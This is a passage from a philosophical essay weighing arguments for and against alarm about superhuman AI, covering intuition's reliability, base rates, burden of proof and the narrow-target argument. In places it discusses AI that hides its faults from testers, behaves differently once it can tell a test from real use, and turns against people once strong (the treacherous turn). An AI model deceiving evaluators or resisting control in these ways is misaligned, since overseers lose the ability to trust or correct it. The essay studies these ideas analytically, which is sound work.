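This is a fair complaint about some arguments for alarm, but the domain argument doesn't depend on those answers, and it weakens them along with the sceptic's comparisons. An autonomous AI agent called Luci made much the same point in a comment under the post, arguing that putting an unprecedented system into a category with past cases is as hard to justify as taking it out of every category.

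The best reply to the general charge is that the domain argument does apply to other technologies and gives sensible results there. Regulators require drug trials because they don't trust a chemist's intuition that a new molecule is harmless. But a doctor's expectation that patients will forget a pill they have to take four times a day is still useful, because the patients haven't changed. The drug is new in one respect and familiar in others, and people already adjust their trust in intuition to match. The railway was also only partly new to the investor, who knew about boilers and impatient travellers, whereas the charge works only if a technology is either wholly familiar or wholly unfamiliar.

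Superhuman AI would still be a more extreme case than most. Railways moved people faster, but people still ran them. Humans remained the best planners through every earlier technology, and superhuman AI would change that. This is a reason to expect less of our experience to carry over, though we can't infer from it how much less.

### Similar disputes in philosophy

Philosophers have had several disputes about how far distrust of intuition spreads once it starts.

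Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that we should disregard some moral intuitions because of where they come from. Most people think it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors could only kill at close quarters, so we evolved a strong emotional reaction to pushing people but not to throwing switches. He thought this difference had no moral significance, whereas the judgment that five deaths are worse than one has a rational basis. Kahane (2011) replied in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that evolution also explains why we think pain is bad and why we care about other people, and utilitarians need both beliefs. He imagines a man who obsessively counts the blades of grass in his backyard, and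 a critic who tells him it would be less arbitrary to count all the grass in the world, which doesn't help if the counting is pointless. Similarly, someone who dismisses the feeling that AI catastrophe is absurd, but relies on a feeling that intelligent beings seek power, should check whether both feelings have the same origin. Kahane doubts that evolution steered our moral beliefs toward any independent moral truth, but experience has corrected our intuitions about people and machines many times, so we can distrust intuitions about AI where we lack such experience without distrusting them where we have it.

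Sceptical theists use the limits of human understanding to defend belief in God. Their opponents argue that because nobody can find a good reason for a perfect being to let a fawn die slowly after a forest fire, there is probably no such reason, and so probably no perfect being. Sceptical theists answer that the goods we know about may not be representative of the goods there are, so our failure to find a reason shows very little. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* (2003), object that ordinary moral decisions rely on the same inference. A bystander who could easily stop a murder looks for a reason not to, finds none, and concludes that there isn't one. If unknown goods might well justify God in doing nothing, they might justify the bystander too. So if the doubt is strong enough to protect theism, it also undermines everyday morality, although some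 defenders, as in *Deontological Sceptical Theism Proved* (2023), deny that their view leads to moral scepticism. The domain argument would likewise prove too much if it implied that an engineer who finds an AI system deleting a hospital's records should leave it running in case it has reasons beyond human understanding. For now it doesn't imply this, because it concerns AI that nobody has yet built, whereas sceptical theists are talking about events in the same world where bystanders make their decisions. That difference will shrink if superhuman AI arrives and people have to decide whether to overrule it.

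Edouard Machery defends a more limited distrust in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), which is about the imaginary cases philosophers use to test their theories. Experimenters have found that people's answers to many of these cases vary with how the case is presented and with the group the people belong to, and Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about most of them. But he thinks everyday judgments about knowledge, causes, and right and wrong are reliable. He attributes the trouble to particular features of the imaginary cases, including that they are unusual and that they separate properties that normally go together, so his distrust applies only where such features occur. The second feature fits superhuman AI especially well. In people, skill at long-term planning comes with a body, a childhood and a need for other people, and a machine could have the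 skill without the rest. Judgments about AI also vary with presentation, since the public's estimates of extinction risk dropped a millionfold when a survey asked for odds instead of a percentage. The main difference is that a philosopher can stipulate all the relevant facts of an imaginary case. Nobody can do that for superhuman AI, so people may misjudge it because they lack facts, even if nothing has disturbed their judgment.

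### Whether the argument undermines itself

The claim that superhuman AI lies outside our experience is itself a claim about superhuman AI. If our intuitions on that subject deserve little weight, it is fair to ask why we should trust this one. Cappelen makes the same complaint about Machery in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*. Machery holds that people judge unusual cases unreliably, but throughout his book he relies on his own ability to tell which cases are unusual.

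Part of the answer is that people can recognize the limits of their experience without understanding what lies beyond them. Someone who opens a book in an unknown script can tell that they can't read it just by knowing which scripts they have learned. Similarly, people can see that nobody has a track record of judging superhuman AI without having any insight into it. But this supports only the careful version of the domain argument. It doesn't show that superhuman AI is so different that our experience fails to carry over. Showing that requires comparing it with people and machines, and intuition probably plays some part in judging how alike they are.

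Even so, an unreliable person's judgment that they are unreliable can be good evidence. If a guest at a party says he is too drunk to drive, people believe him, although drunk people have poor judgment. Sober people rarely say this, so the remark is evidence that he is drunk, even if drunk people say it more or less at random.

The impression that superhuman AI is alien can work in the same way. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that superhuman AI is inside or outside the range where our intuition works. If it is inside, suppose there is only a 10% chance that it will wrongly strike us as outside. If it is outside, our intuition is no better than a coin toss, so there is a 50% chance that it will strike us as outside. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it really is outside, given that it strikes us that way, is

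(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The impression that superhuman AI is unfamiliar raises the probability that it is outside the range from 50% to 83%, even though intuition is no more reliable than a coin toss if AI is outside it. On the same numbers, the impression that superhuman AI is familiar raises the probability that it is inside the range from 50% to only 64%.

These figures depend on the coin toss. People readily see faces in clouds and human motives in chatbots, so they may tend to find alien things familiar. If this tendency is so strong that superhuman AI would seem outside the range only 10% of the time even if it were outside, the impression of strangeness is equally likely either way and is not evidence. So the self-defeat charge isn't fatal, but it shows that a vague sense of strangeness is weak support for premise 2. It would be better to specify what is strange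 about superhuman AI and what isn't.

### A limited version

Kahane suggests a way to do this. If we can at least roughly estimate how strongly evolution has shaped each of our moral beliefs, he says, we should lower our confidence in each belief in proportion, and we needn't become sceptics about all of them. He warns that a lot of beliefs may still turn out to be in trouble. A version of the domain argument on the same model would be:

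1. Intuition has a track record only on the respects of a case that people have dealt with before.
2. Superhuman AI is familiar in some respects and unfamiliar in others.
3. Where intuition has no track record, it deserves little weight.

Conclusion: intuition deserves little weight on the unfamiliar respects of superhuman AI, but keeps more of its usual weight on the familiar ones.

Much of the setting in which superhuman AI would be built is familiar. Companies would probably build it while competing with each other, and companies sometimes cut testing short when a rival is about to release a product. Complicated software tends to fail in conditions that nobody tested. People and organizations often pursue whatever earns a reward, even if it isn't what the person offering the reward wanted. Someone who has managed a sales team or a software project has useful intuitions about all of this.

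The motives of a mind made by training are unfamiliar to us. Developers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and any motives it ends up with are a by-product, not something the developers wrote in. We understand other people partly by imagining ourselves in their place, which works because they resemble us. An AI that learned from human writing might have humanlike motives or might only write as if it did, and a conversation with it could feel much the same either way.

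A case can be unusual without making our judgments about it unreliable. Cappelen points out that we can easily make judgments about orange elephants, even though there are none. If seven of them walk into a room that already contains one orange, two pink and one grey elephant, anybody can work out that the room now has eight orange elephants, because counting works the same way whatever color the elephants are. Likewise, whether a company would release a superhuman AI too early depends mostly on the company. The nature of the AI matters much more for predicting what it would do after its release.

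Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, show how to judge an unusual case by splitting it into ordinary parts. In their example, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home from work. He phones a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones, but this is a different woman. By coincidence, his wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. Paul has good reason to believe that his wife is in hospital, and she is, but in a study across 23 countries between 70% and 90% of people judged that he doesn't know it. Only the coincidence is odd. A phone call about a stranger doesn't give Paul knowledge about his wife, and his belief that she is in hospital is true if she is. We can judge each part separately and combine the results, because neither judgment affects the other.

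The parts of the AI case can affect each other. A superhuman AI might advise a company's managers on how to compete, or test its own successors, which would make experience with companies run by people a less reliable guide. So the method should work better before companies hand important decisions to such a system than afterward.

We can also learn only so much about the whole from its familiar parts. Suppose one route to catastrophe requires a company to release a superhuman AI without adequate testing, and the AI to have motives that bring it into conflict with people. Experience with companies might justify an 80% probability for the first step. If we know so little about the second that anything from 5% to 90% seems reasonable, the probability of both is between 4% and 72%, so knowing about companies has hardly narrowed the range. But if experience suggested only a 10% chance of a careless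 release, the probability of both would be at most 9%, even with the same uncertainty about the AI's motives. Knowledge of the familiar step can therefore cap the risk from that route, though not from others. It can't set a minimum, because the unfamiliar step might have a probability close to zero.

A list of what is familiar and unfamiliar about superhuman AI could also easily leave out things that matter. *But AI is Different* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a similar omission by the factions of the Russian Revolution. They argued intensely about such things as "the working class" versus "the people", but none of them anticipated the ideas Patel thinks are far more relevant to economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange.

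### Extrapolating past known conditions

Experience can mislead us even about a familiar subject if the conditions change. Anders Sandberg discusses an example in *Don't Worry*. In 1940 Scientific American ran an article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", about the fear that uranium experiments might blow up New York. French physicists had tried to start a chain reaction in uranium under water, but the neutrons released by the splitting atoms were too fast to split many more atoms, so the reaction died out. The physicists warned that this might be true only of their own setup, but according to the article most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. Within five years, engineers had built reactors, which slow the neutrons down, and bombs from materials that fast neutrons can split.

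Sandberg thinks people make the same mistake when they argue that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous. He lists three conditions under which evidence that something can't happen in known conditions would support a forecast about new ones:

1. Nobody can change the conditions.
2. The result extends smoothly to the new conditions.
3. The impossibility is relevant to the risk.

He joins the three conditions with "or", but the third seems necessary in every case, because an irrelevant impossibility shouldn't reassure anyone. His own example is the claim that AI will always make some things up. Even if that is true, people also make things up and can still be dangerous. The first two conditions, both of which failed in 1940, are real alternatives, because the extrapolation only has to be sound if somebody can change the circumstances.

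The 1940 article is an example of misplaced reassurance, but reassurance can also be justified. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly calculated that it wouldn't. They were extrapolating well beyond anything they had observed, but they had a well-tested theory to work from. So people can satisfy the second condition without direct experience if they understand the underlying laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes an AI's motives.

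Sandberg's conditions also help show how far we can rely on experience with the familiar aspects of superhuman AI. Experience with competition should extend fairly smoothly while people own and run the companies, although governments can change the conditions of competition through regulation. Experience with software extends less well. Untested conditions will probably keep producing surprises, but a superhuman AI, unlike an ordinary bug, might try to hide its faults from the people looking for them. Experience with incentives may not apply well to training, because a commission only redirects motives a salesperson already has, while training helps create an AI's motives.

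Evidence about motives meets the conditions least well. Developers keep changing their training methods, so the first condition fails, and an AI's behavior may change once it can tell a test from real use, so the second is doubtful. Alarmists usually make this point about good behavior, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, where an AI cooperates only while it is too weak to win a conflict and turns against people once it is strong. But the conditions apply just as much to alarming evidence. An AI's misbehavior in a contrived test today is weak evidence about a much more capable AI trained in a different way.

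Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism. In a shorter version published by the IEET, a technology think tank, he explains that both appeal to a gap between humans and a superior mind to block an ordinary inference from what we observe. He adds that both may greatly limit what we can claim to know. If the possibility of a treacherous turn blocks the inference completely, nothing an AI does could count as evidence that it is safe.

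Almeida and Oppy's work suggests that a complete block is hard to defend. They use Bayes' theorem to show that failing to find a reason for some evil is at least weak evidence that there isn't one, unless we were certain to fail even if one existed. By the same reasoning, passing a safety test is at least weak evidence that an AI is safe, unless a dangerous AI was certain to pass too. If our initial credence that an AI is dangerous is 50%, and a safe AI always passes the test while a dangerous one passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers that credence to about 44%. Ten passes would lower it to about 10% if each test were an independent chance to catch a dangerous AI. But an AI that can recognize one test can probably recognize ten similar ones, so the right figure might not be far below 44%. Good behavior is therefore some evidence of safety, and it is stronger evidence when the behavior would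 be harder to fake.

### Forecasting a win without the moves

People can sometimes predict how something will end without knowing how it works. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves and would make the same guesses for a weaker grandmaster. He asks what he then expects to see when he believes that Kasparov is the better player, and answers that he expects Kasparov to win.

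The same is true of chess programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, and today's programs are much stronger. A beginner who plays one of them can be almost certain of losing but have no idea how it will happen. A beginner who could predict all the program's moves could play as well as it does, and would no longer have reason to be so sure of losing.

*But AI is Different* argues that since we still can't agree on what ended slavery, despite having full archives, predictions about an unprecedented system should fare even worse. This argument is weakened by the fact that explaining how something came about is a different task from forecasting that it will happen. For example, two commentators can disagree about which move lost a game even though both were sure beforehand who would win.

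The forecast about chess relies on fixed rules, an agreed definition of winning, and our knowledge that programmers built the program to win. People have also watched such programs play a huge number of games, so intuitions about who will win now have an excellent track record.

It was much harder to forecast when the programs would become that good. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. According to *Chess and Informatics*, he won the bet, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5. Ten years later, programs were defeating grandmasters. The researchers knew the rules of chess as well as anyone, but they couldn't work out from them how quickly programs would improve.

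The wider world has no fixed rules, so people can refuse to play, change the game, or switch the program off. The starting position also matters a great deal. A chess program that starts with only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces will lose to any competent player. A superhuman AI might start with very little, or companies might already have put it in charge of factories and computer networks. Intelligence also doesn't help with some problems, such as winning a fair lottery.

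The chess example supports a conditional forecast. If a superhuman AI and humanity wanted incompatible things, and the AI started with reasonable means to pursue its aims, it would probably get its way, even if nobody could say how. This is a good reply to people who dismiss catastrophe because no one can describe it step by step, but it doesn't show that there would be a conflict. If the AI wanted what people want, the same reasoning would favor a good outcome, by means nobody foresaw. Chess can't help us choose between these possibilities, because everyone knows what a chess program is trying to do. Alarm therefore requires a separate reason to expect conflict, such as instrumental convergence.

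## The case for reassurance: ignorance, track records and the burden of proof

If distrust of intuition favors neither side, people who feel relaxed about superhuman AI also need a reason besides intuition. Many of them point out that humanity has adopted one powerful technology after another without knowing where each would lead, and has so far survived them all.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

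The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) turned this thought into an argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He thinks most Americans have never lived through radical technological change, and that AI is about to change that. Nobody had any real idea at the beginning what printing or fossil fuels would do. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still choose to have the printing press. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies imperfectly, but no one is good at predicting anything further out.

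Cowen concludes that the right attitude to superhuman AI is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely and catastrophe is a distant possibility like all the others. He declines to answer the arguments for catastrophe one by one, because he thinks the arguing itself misleads people. In his view, destroying is easier than creating, so anyone who imagines the future from a blank slate will find destruction easy to describe, struggle to see how a changed society would function, and grow gloomier the longer they continue. At some point, he says, a person's "inner Hayekian" has to take over. Friedrich Hayek argued that societies coordinate through the choices of millions of people, using knowledge that no planner could collect. If Hayek was right, we should expect to be unable to describe how people will cope with AI, even if they will cope well.

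The argument seems strongest in this form:

1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of earlier radical technologies.
2. The long-run effects of superhuman AI are at least as hard to foresee.
3. When nobody can foresee the effects of something, specific forecasts about it deserve little weight, including forecasts of catastrophe.
4. Without a forecast worth relying on, people should expect what has usually happened.
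5. Earlier radical technologies did not destroy humanity, and most of them made life better.

Conclusion: people should not be much alarmed about superhuman AI.

Cowen doesn't state the argument this way, but he needs something like premises 4 and 5. The first three only take away reasons, both for alarm and for confidence in a good outcome. Cowen has some of that confidence, since he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. But this is a long-term prediction about a radical technology, and he says no one is good at making those.

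His essay also argues for going ahead with AI. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that the calm period is ending anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option, and that if Americans wait, China may take the lead. He concludes that we should "take the plunge", although he supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it. Even if he is right, his argument gives a reason to go ahead without showing that it is safe to do so. People fleeing a burning airport might sensibly board a plane they think has a 30% chance of crashing.

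### From ignorance to safety

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be comforted by having no idea what was going to happen. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he thought survival was more likely, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He wasn't sure what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three possibilities: that very few things threaten to kill humanity, that catastrophe is only one of many possible futures, and that an unproved danger counts as no danger.

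One argument for reassurance is that catastrophe is only one future among many, but theebbing probability this gives depends entirely on how someone lists the futures. Alexander's aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor or convert us to their religion, or they might have died long ago. Someone who lists a hundred such possibilities, only one of which kills everyone, might put the chance of that one at 1%. They would have reached a different figure if they had split the missionaries into fifty denominations or the attack into fifty kinds of weapon.

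Cowen may therefore be right that every specific future is unlikely, but this has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose there are a thousand possible futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. If three of them are catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3%, and if four hundred are, it is 40%. Premise 3 wrongly treats catastrophe as a specific forecast. A story in which an AI releases a particular virus in a particular year deserves a low credence, but the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe in some way covers a great many stories, so it can be much more likely than any one of them.

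The idea that an unproved danger counts as no danger is easier to answer. Alexander gives an example from the start of the Covid pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found that nobody had studied whether the new virus spread between people, and reassured the public that there was no evidence it did. Textbooks have long treated this kind of argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Yet scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence, as Bayindir and colleagues point out in a paper that supports a Bayesian explanation of why some of these arguments are stronger than others. As with safety tests, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find something. If ten good studies had looked for transmission and seen none, the doctors would have had grounds for reassurance, but with no studies they had none. Nobody has been able to study a superhuman AI, so the lack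 of proof that one would be dangerous is closer to the case with no studies. Alexander also says that someone with no information should choose 50%, which depends on a disputed rule about total ignorance.

### What nobody can conceive of

Another doubt is whether superintelligence can be usefully defined. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that it can, because by hypothesis we can't currently conceive of it. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder, not a definition. He thinks that if people may credit an AI with any ability that the laws of physics allow, discussion turns into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, one person supposes that an AI could take over a country's nuclear command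 system. Another answers that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The first then supposes that the AI could brainwash the officers. Fearon says the only rational policy against unlimited threats would be to destroy all work on AI at once, by force if necessary.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have found it hard to conceive of viruses, yet biological warfare is a real risk. They write that Fearon "seems" to use his question as a reason to discount the threat from superintelligence. That reading may be unfair, because his chapter is about whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence. When he lists five security problems that advanced AI might cause, he says he has no considered views on the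 one about AIs acting with their own agency.

Their virus example works against anyone who treats the difficulty of conceiving of superhuman AI as evidence of safety. But it shows only that things people couldn't conceive of sometimes happen, not how often. People who had never heard of viruses also had a long record of epidemics, and we don't have a comparable record for superhuman AI.

Fearon more usefully suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do. It could not send anything faster than light, or know which way a general will attack if he decides by privately flipping a coin. It might design a brilliant swarm of drones, but people would still have to build factories and agree on thousands of small decisions before the drones existed. The first two limits rest on physics and a lack of information, not on a feeling about what is absurd, so the domain argument doesn't weaken them.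 They count against stories in which an AI can do anything it likes, but they don't show that people would stay in control, because humans came to dominate other animals without being able to predict coin flips.

### Choosing the comparison

The remaining premises, 4 and 5, form the argument from past cases. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases, and the hard part is choosing the set. Alexander gives two sets that lead to opposite estimates. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But by his count, an early human or prehuman species gave rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and the new species wiped out the old, which suggests a risk of about 100%. Users of LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

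Both numbers are too extreme. A hundred harmless inventions don't justify complete confidence in the next one. One standard way to estimate a probability from a short record is

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of cases and k is the number of catastrophes among them. With no catastrophes in a hundred cases, this gives about 0.5%. The real figure could be higher, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

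The 100% figure looks less credible on inspection. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected many possible comparisons and examined what happened to our closest relatives. He concluded that modern humans caused the extinction of perhaps one of the roughly 18 species in the genus Homo, or about 6%, and that changes in climate were the best-supported explanation for most of the others. Some of the species on Alexander's list may also have evolved into their successors rather than being killed by them.

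Freitas Groff's comparisons gave starting estimates of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070. The averages ranged from 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combined them. He calls the exercise rough and says it involved many subjective judgments. These estimates cover only extinction, whereas catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of control. He separately estimated that AI would come to control 5% to 60% of the resources now in human hands. He thinks the risk of catastrophe in the wider sense should fall somewhere between the two ranges. Most of the comparisons don't support a forecast above 50%, but he still thinks they are a reason for concern.

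A more basic problem is that the cases most like superhuman AI are also the rarest. If we replace the hundred inventions with ten that people feared at the time might end humanity, the formula gives 4.5%. If we count only machines that outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, there are no cases yet, and the formula gives 50%, which is its starting assumption.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue against forecasts of AI catastrophe mainly on the grounds that extinction from AI has no suitable comparison class, so an analyst's choice of one comes down to intuition. They contrast this with asteroid risk, where astronomers can use thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data like these can outweigh a person's starting assumptions,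 according to the essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, but nothing comparable exists for AI, so two people who start with different assumptions about it can continue to disagree widely.

Both of Alexander's comparisons are hard to defend without relying on the intuitions in dispute. Whether someone compares superhuman AI with past inventions or with a new species depends on whether they see it as a tool or a rival. Experts already disagree about that, so choosing a comparison mostly restates the disagreement.

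We can do somewhat better by asking why the past cases turned out as they did. People have survived their inventions partly because they decided how to use them and could redesign them after accidents. Animals lost out to humans partly because humans took their land and food, and because no animal had any say in what humans were like. People would design superhuman AI, as they designed the railways, but it would make plans of its own, as humans do. Which similarity matters more depends on how much control designers have over an AI's motives, and we can't learn that from the record of earlier inventions. Premise 4 therefore isn't much help until someone has explained which features of past cases count.

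Base rates still have some use, because checking one historical claim can change the estimate tenfold. Someone who can't decide whether to compare superhuman AI to inventions or to species could give 90% weight to inventions, at 0.5%, and 10% to species. The combined estimate is about 10% with Alexander's figure of 100% for species, but about 1% with the corrected figure of 6%.

The record therefore supports a fairly low starting estimate, perhaps a few percent, but not a negligible one. Reassurance based on that estimate lasts only as long as the arguments for alarm are weak. Someone who starts at 3% and then finds evidence ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should raise their estimate to about 24%. The same evidence would raise a starting estimate of one in a million to only about one in 100,000.

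The track records of individual forecasters can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast events whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they will differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for an entire career without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to be suspicious of an estimate of 1% when the true probability might be one in a million, but it does much less to explain why anyone would say 30%.

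### Who ends up alarmed

If Cowen is right that people argue themselves into alarm, this is a bias in a known direction, which would break the symmetry between the two sides. The little evidence we have doesn't support him. The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study ended it slightly less worried than they began. But they were arguing with sceptics, and Cowen may have meant people who argue alone or with friends who agree with them.

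Destruction is easy to describe only in outline. Sceptics often complain that nobody can explain step by step how an AI would defeat humanity. Stefan Schubert argues that people who imagine future disasters tend to underestimate how strongly others will react once they see the danger. He calls this sleepwalk bias and thinks there is some of it in the debate about AI. If he is right, we should lower our estimates of the risk most for slow, visible routes to catastrophe, and least for those in which an AI hides its aims until it is too late to react.

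Expert opinion may also overrepresent alarm because, as Schubert points out, people who think AI matters less tend to say less about it. Suppose a thousand people read the arguments for catastrophe and a hundred are convinced. If half of the convinced write about the subject, but only one in a hundred of the others do, there will be 50 alarmed writers and 9 unalarmed ones. About 85% of the writers will then be alarmed, compared with 10% of the readers.

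Something like this does seem to have happened. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the case against AI as an existential risk. Most of that case appears in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares being a sceptic at a conference on the threat from advanced AI to sitting through another religion's service. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

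All this is a good reason not to judge the question by how many people take each side. It is a much weaker reason to think the people who are alarmed are wrong, because people would also write more for the side with the better arguments. Most people who study asteroid impacts for a living probably thought impacts were worth worrying about before they started, but large asteroids are still dangerous.

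The same selection happens among the people who build AI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to take a job making it, and those who come to fear it sometimes leave, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Those who stay may have salaries and shares to protect, but alarm could also serve their interests. Technology executives signed a public statement in 2023 that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and some critics think such talk helps sell AI by making it sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it had caused the boom in investment, for which the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

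Investors' optimism is even weaker evidence. A person who gives extinction a 20% chance can still buy shares in an AI company, because their investments won't matter if everyone dies. Share prices can therefore be high even when investors are privately quite alarmed. Anyone who discounts safety researchers' fears because of selection effects should also discount the calm of engineers and shareholders, and then look at the arguments.

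### The burden of proof

When base rates and head counts don't settle a dispute, people often argue about who has the burden of proof. Sceptics say that anyone who predicts the end of humanity must show that it is coming, and that until then everyone else can carry on. Alexander, by contrast, tells Cowen that anyone who calls the risk remote needs to make a specific case.

In *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford explain why such demands don't settle what to believe. Law needs a burden of proof, they say, because it aims at practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, which doesn't have to pass any threshold. Suppose a criminal court and a civil court agree that the evidence makes it 70% likely that a driver caused a crash. The criminal court should acquit, because 70% leaves reasonable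 doubt, but the civil court should award damages, because it requires only that the claim be more likely true than not.

A later paper, *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), replies that ordinary arguments also have a burden of proof, which resembles the legal one in some ways but not others. That seems right as a rule of conversation. If a dinner guest announces that AI will kill us all by 2035, the others can reasonably expect some reasons. But if the guest has none, the others keep the credence they had before.

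Treating the burden of proof as a guide to probability also leads to a contradiction. Nobody can prove either that superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe or that it wouldn't. If every unproved claim had a probability near zero, both of these would, but their probabilities must add up to 100%. People usually avoid the problem by applying the rule only to the claim they already find absurd, but then they are relying on the same intuition that the domain argument gave them reason to distrust.

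Narayanan and Kapoor make better use of the burden of proof, holding that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing their models openly must therefore justify this to the public, and they think a forecaster's guess is not enough. This principle is about legitimate government and doesn't imply that the risk is small. An official could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still agree that the government hasn't yet justified a ban. Other people would require developers to show first that their systems are safe. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, holds that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. An official persuaded by Price might come to support the ban while still putting the chance of catastrophe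 at 10%.

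## The case for alarm from structure: narrow targets and shared incentives

A low starting estimate of the risk, based on past inventions, is reassuring only until a good argument for alarm raises it. The best-known candidates are structural arguments, which reason from general features of goals, incentives or training and don't require anyone to picture what a superhuman AI would do. People who use them can agree that gut feelings about AI are worthless, much as a mathematician can prove things about a ten-dimensional shape that nobody can visualize. The premises of these arguments may still rely on intuition, however.

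### Eight purple whales

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that uncertainty about the future doesn't justify a middling probability. Many people settle on one because they have heard both hopeful and frightening stories about AI and know the future is hard to predict. But suppose someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One author could fill a book with stories in which this happens, and another could fill a book with stories in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the chance about 50%. The prediction is so specific that it will almost certainly fail unless whoever is steering the world wants eight purple whales. Yudkowsky and Soares think a future that is good for humans is specific in the same way.

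The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the two never cleanly lay out their premises, so any numbered version is partly a reconstruction. Their argument, the narrow-target argument, seems to be:

1. Researchers will probably build superhuman AI that steers the future toward some goal.
2. Only a small share of the goals it could have would lead to a future that is good for humans.
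3. Developers have little control over which goal it gets.
4. If nobody controls which goal it gets, it will probably get one of the others.

Conclusion: superhuman AI will probably steer toward a future that is bad for humans.

If this is right, ignorance is a reason for alarm. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and one of them wins. A buyer who knows nothing about the draw should expect to lose. They should put their chance of winning at one in a million, not 50%, because they have no reason to expect their ticket to win rather than any other. Likewise, someone with no idea what a superhuman AI would want should expect it to want something other than what is good for us.

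The narrow-target argument would be a serious reply to the symmetry objection. Doubt about intuition moves a forecast toward the fallback probability, and the argument implies that this fallback is close to 100%. Giving up our intuitions would then make most of us far more worried.

### How to count goals

One argument for reassurance treated catastrophe as a single item on a long list of possible futures. It failed because its conclusion depended on how someone wrote the list. The narrow-target argument treats survival as the single item instead, and it has the same problem.

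A LessWrong post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates this with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Each method treats the possibilities evenly, but the methods define those possibilities differently. According to the post, "a random goal" is just as ambiguous as "a random line".

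One commenter replied that the ambiguity hardly matters, because goals that are good for people are a tiny share of the total by almost any way of counting. The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, an extremely small fraction would produce one with legs. Most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals, because evolution doesn't pick DNA at random.

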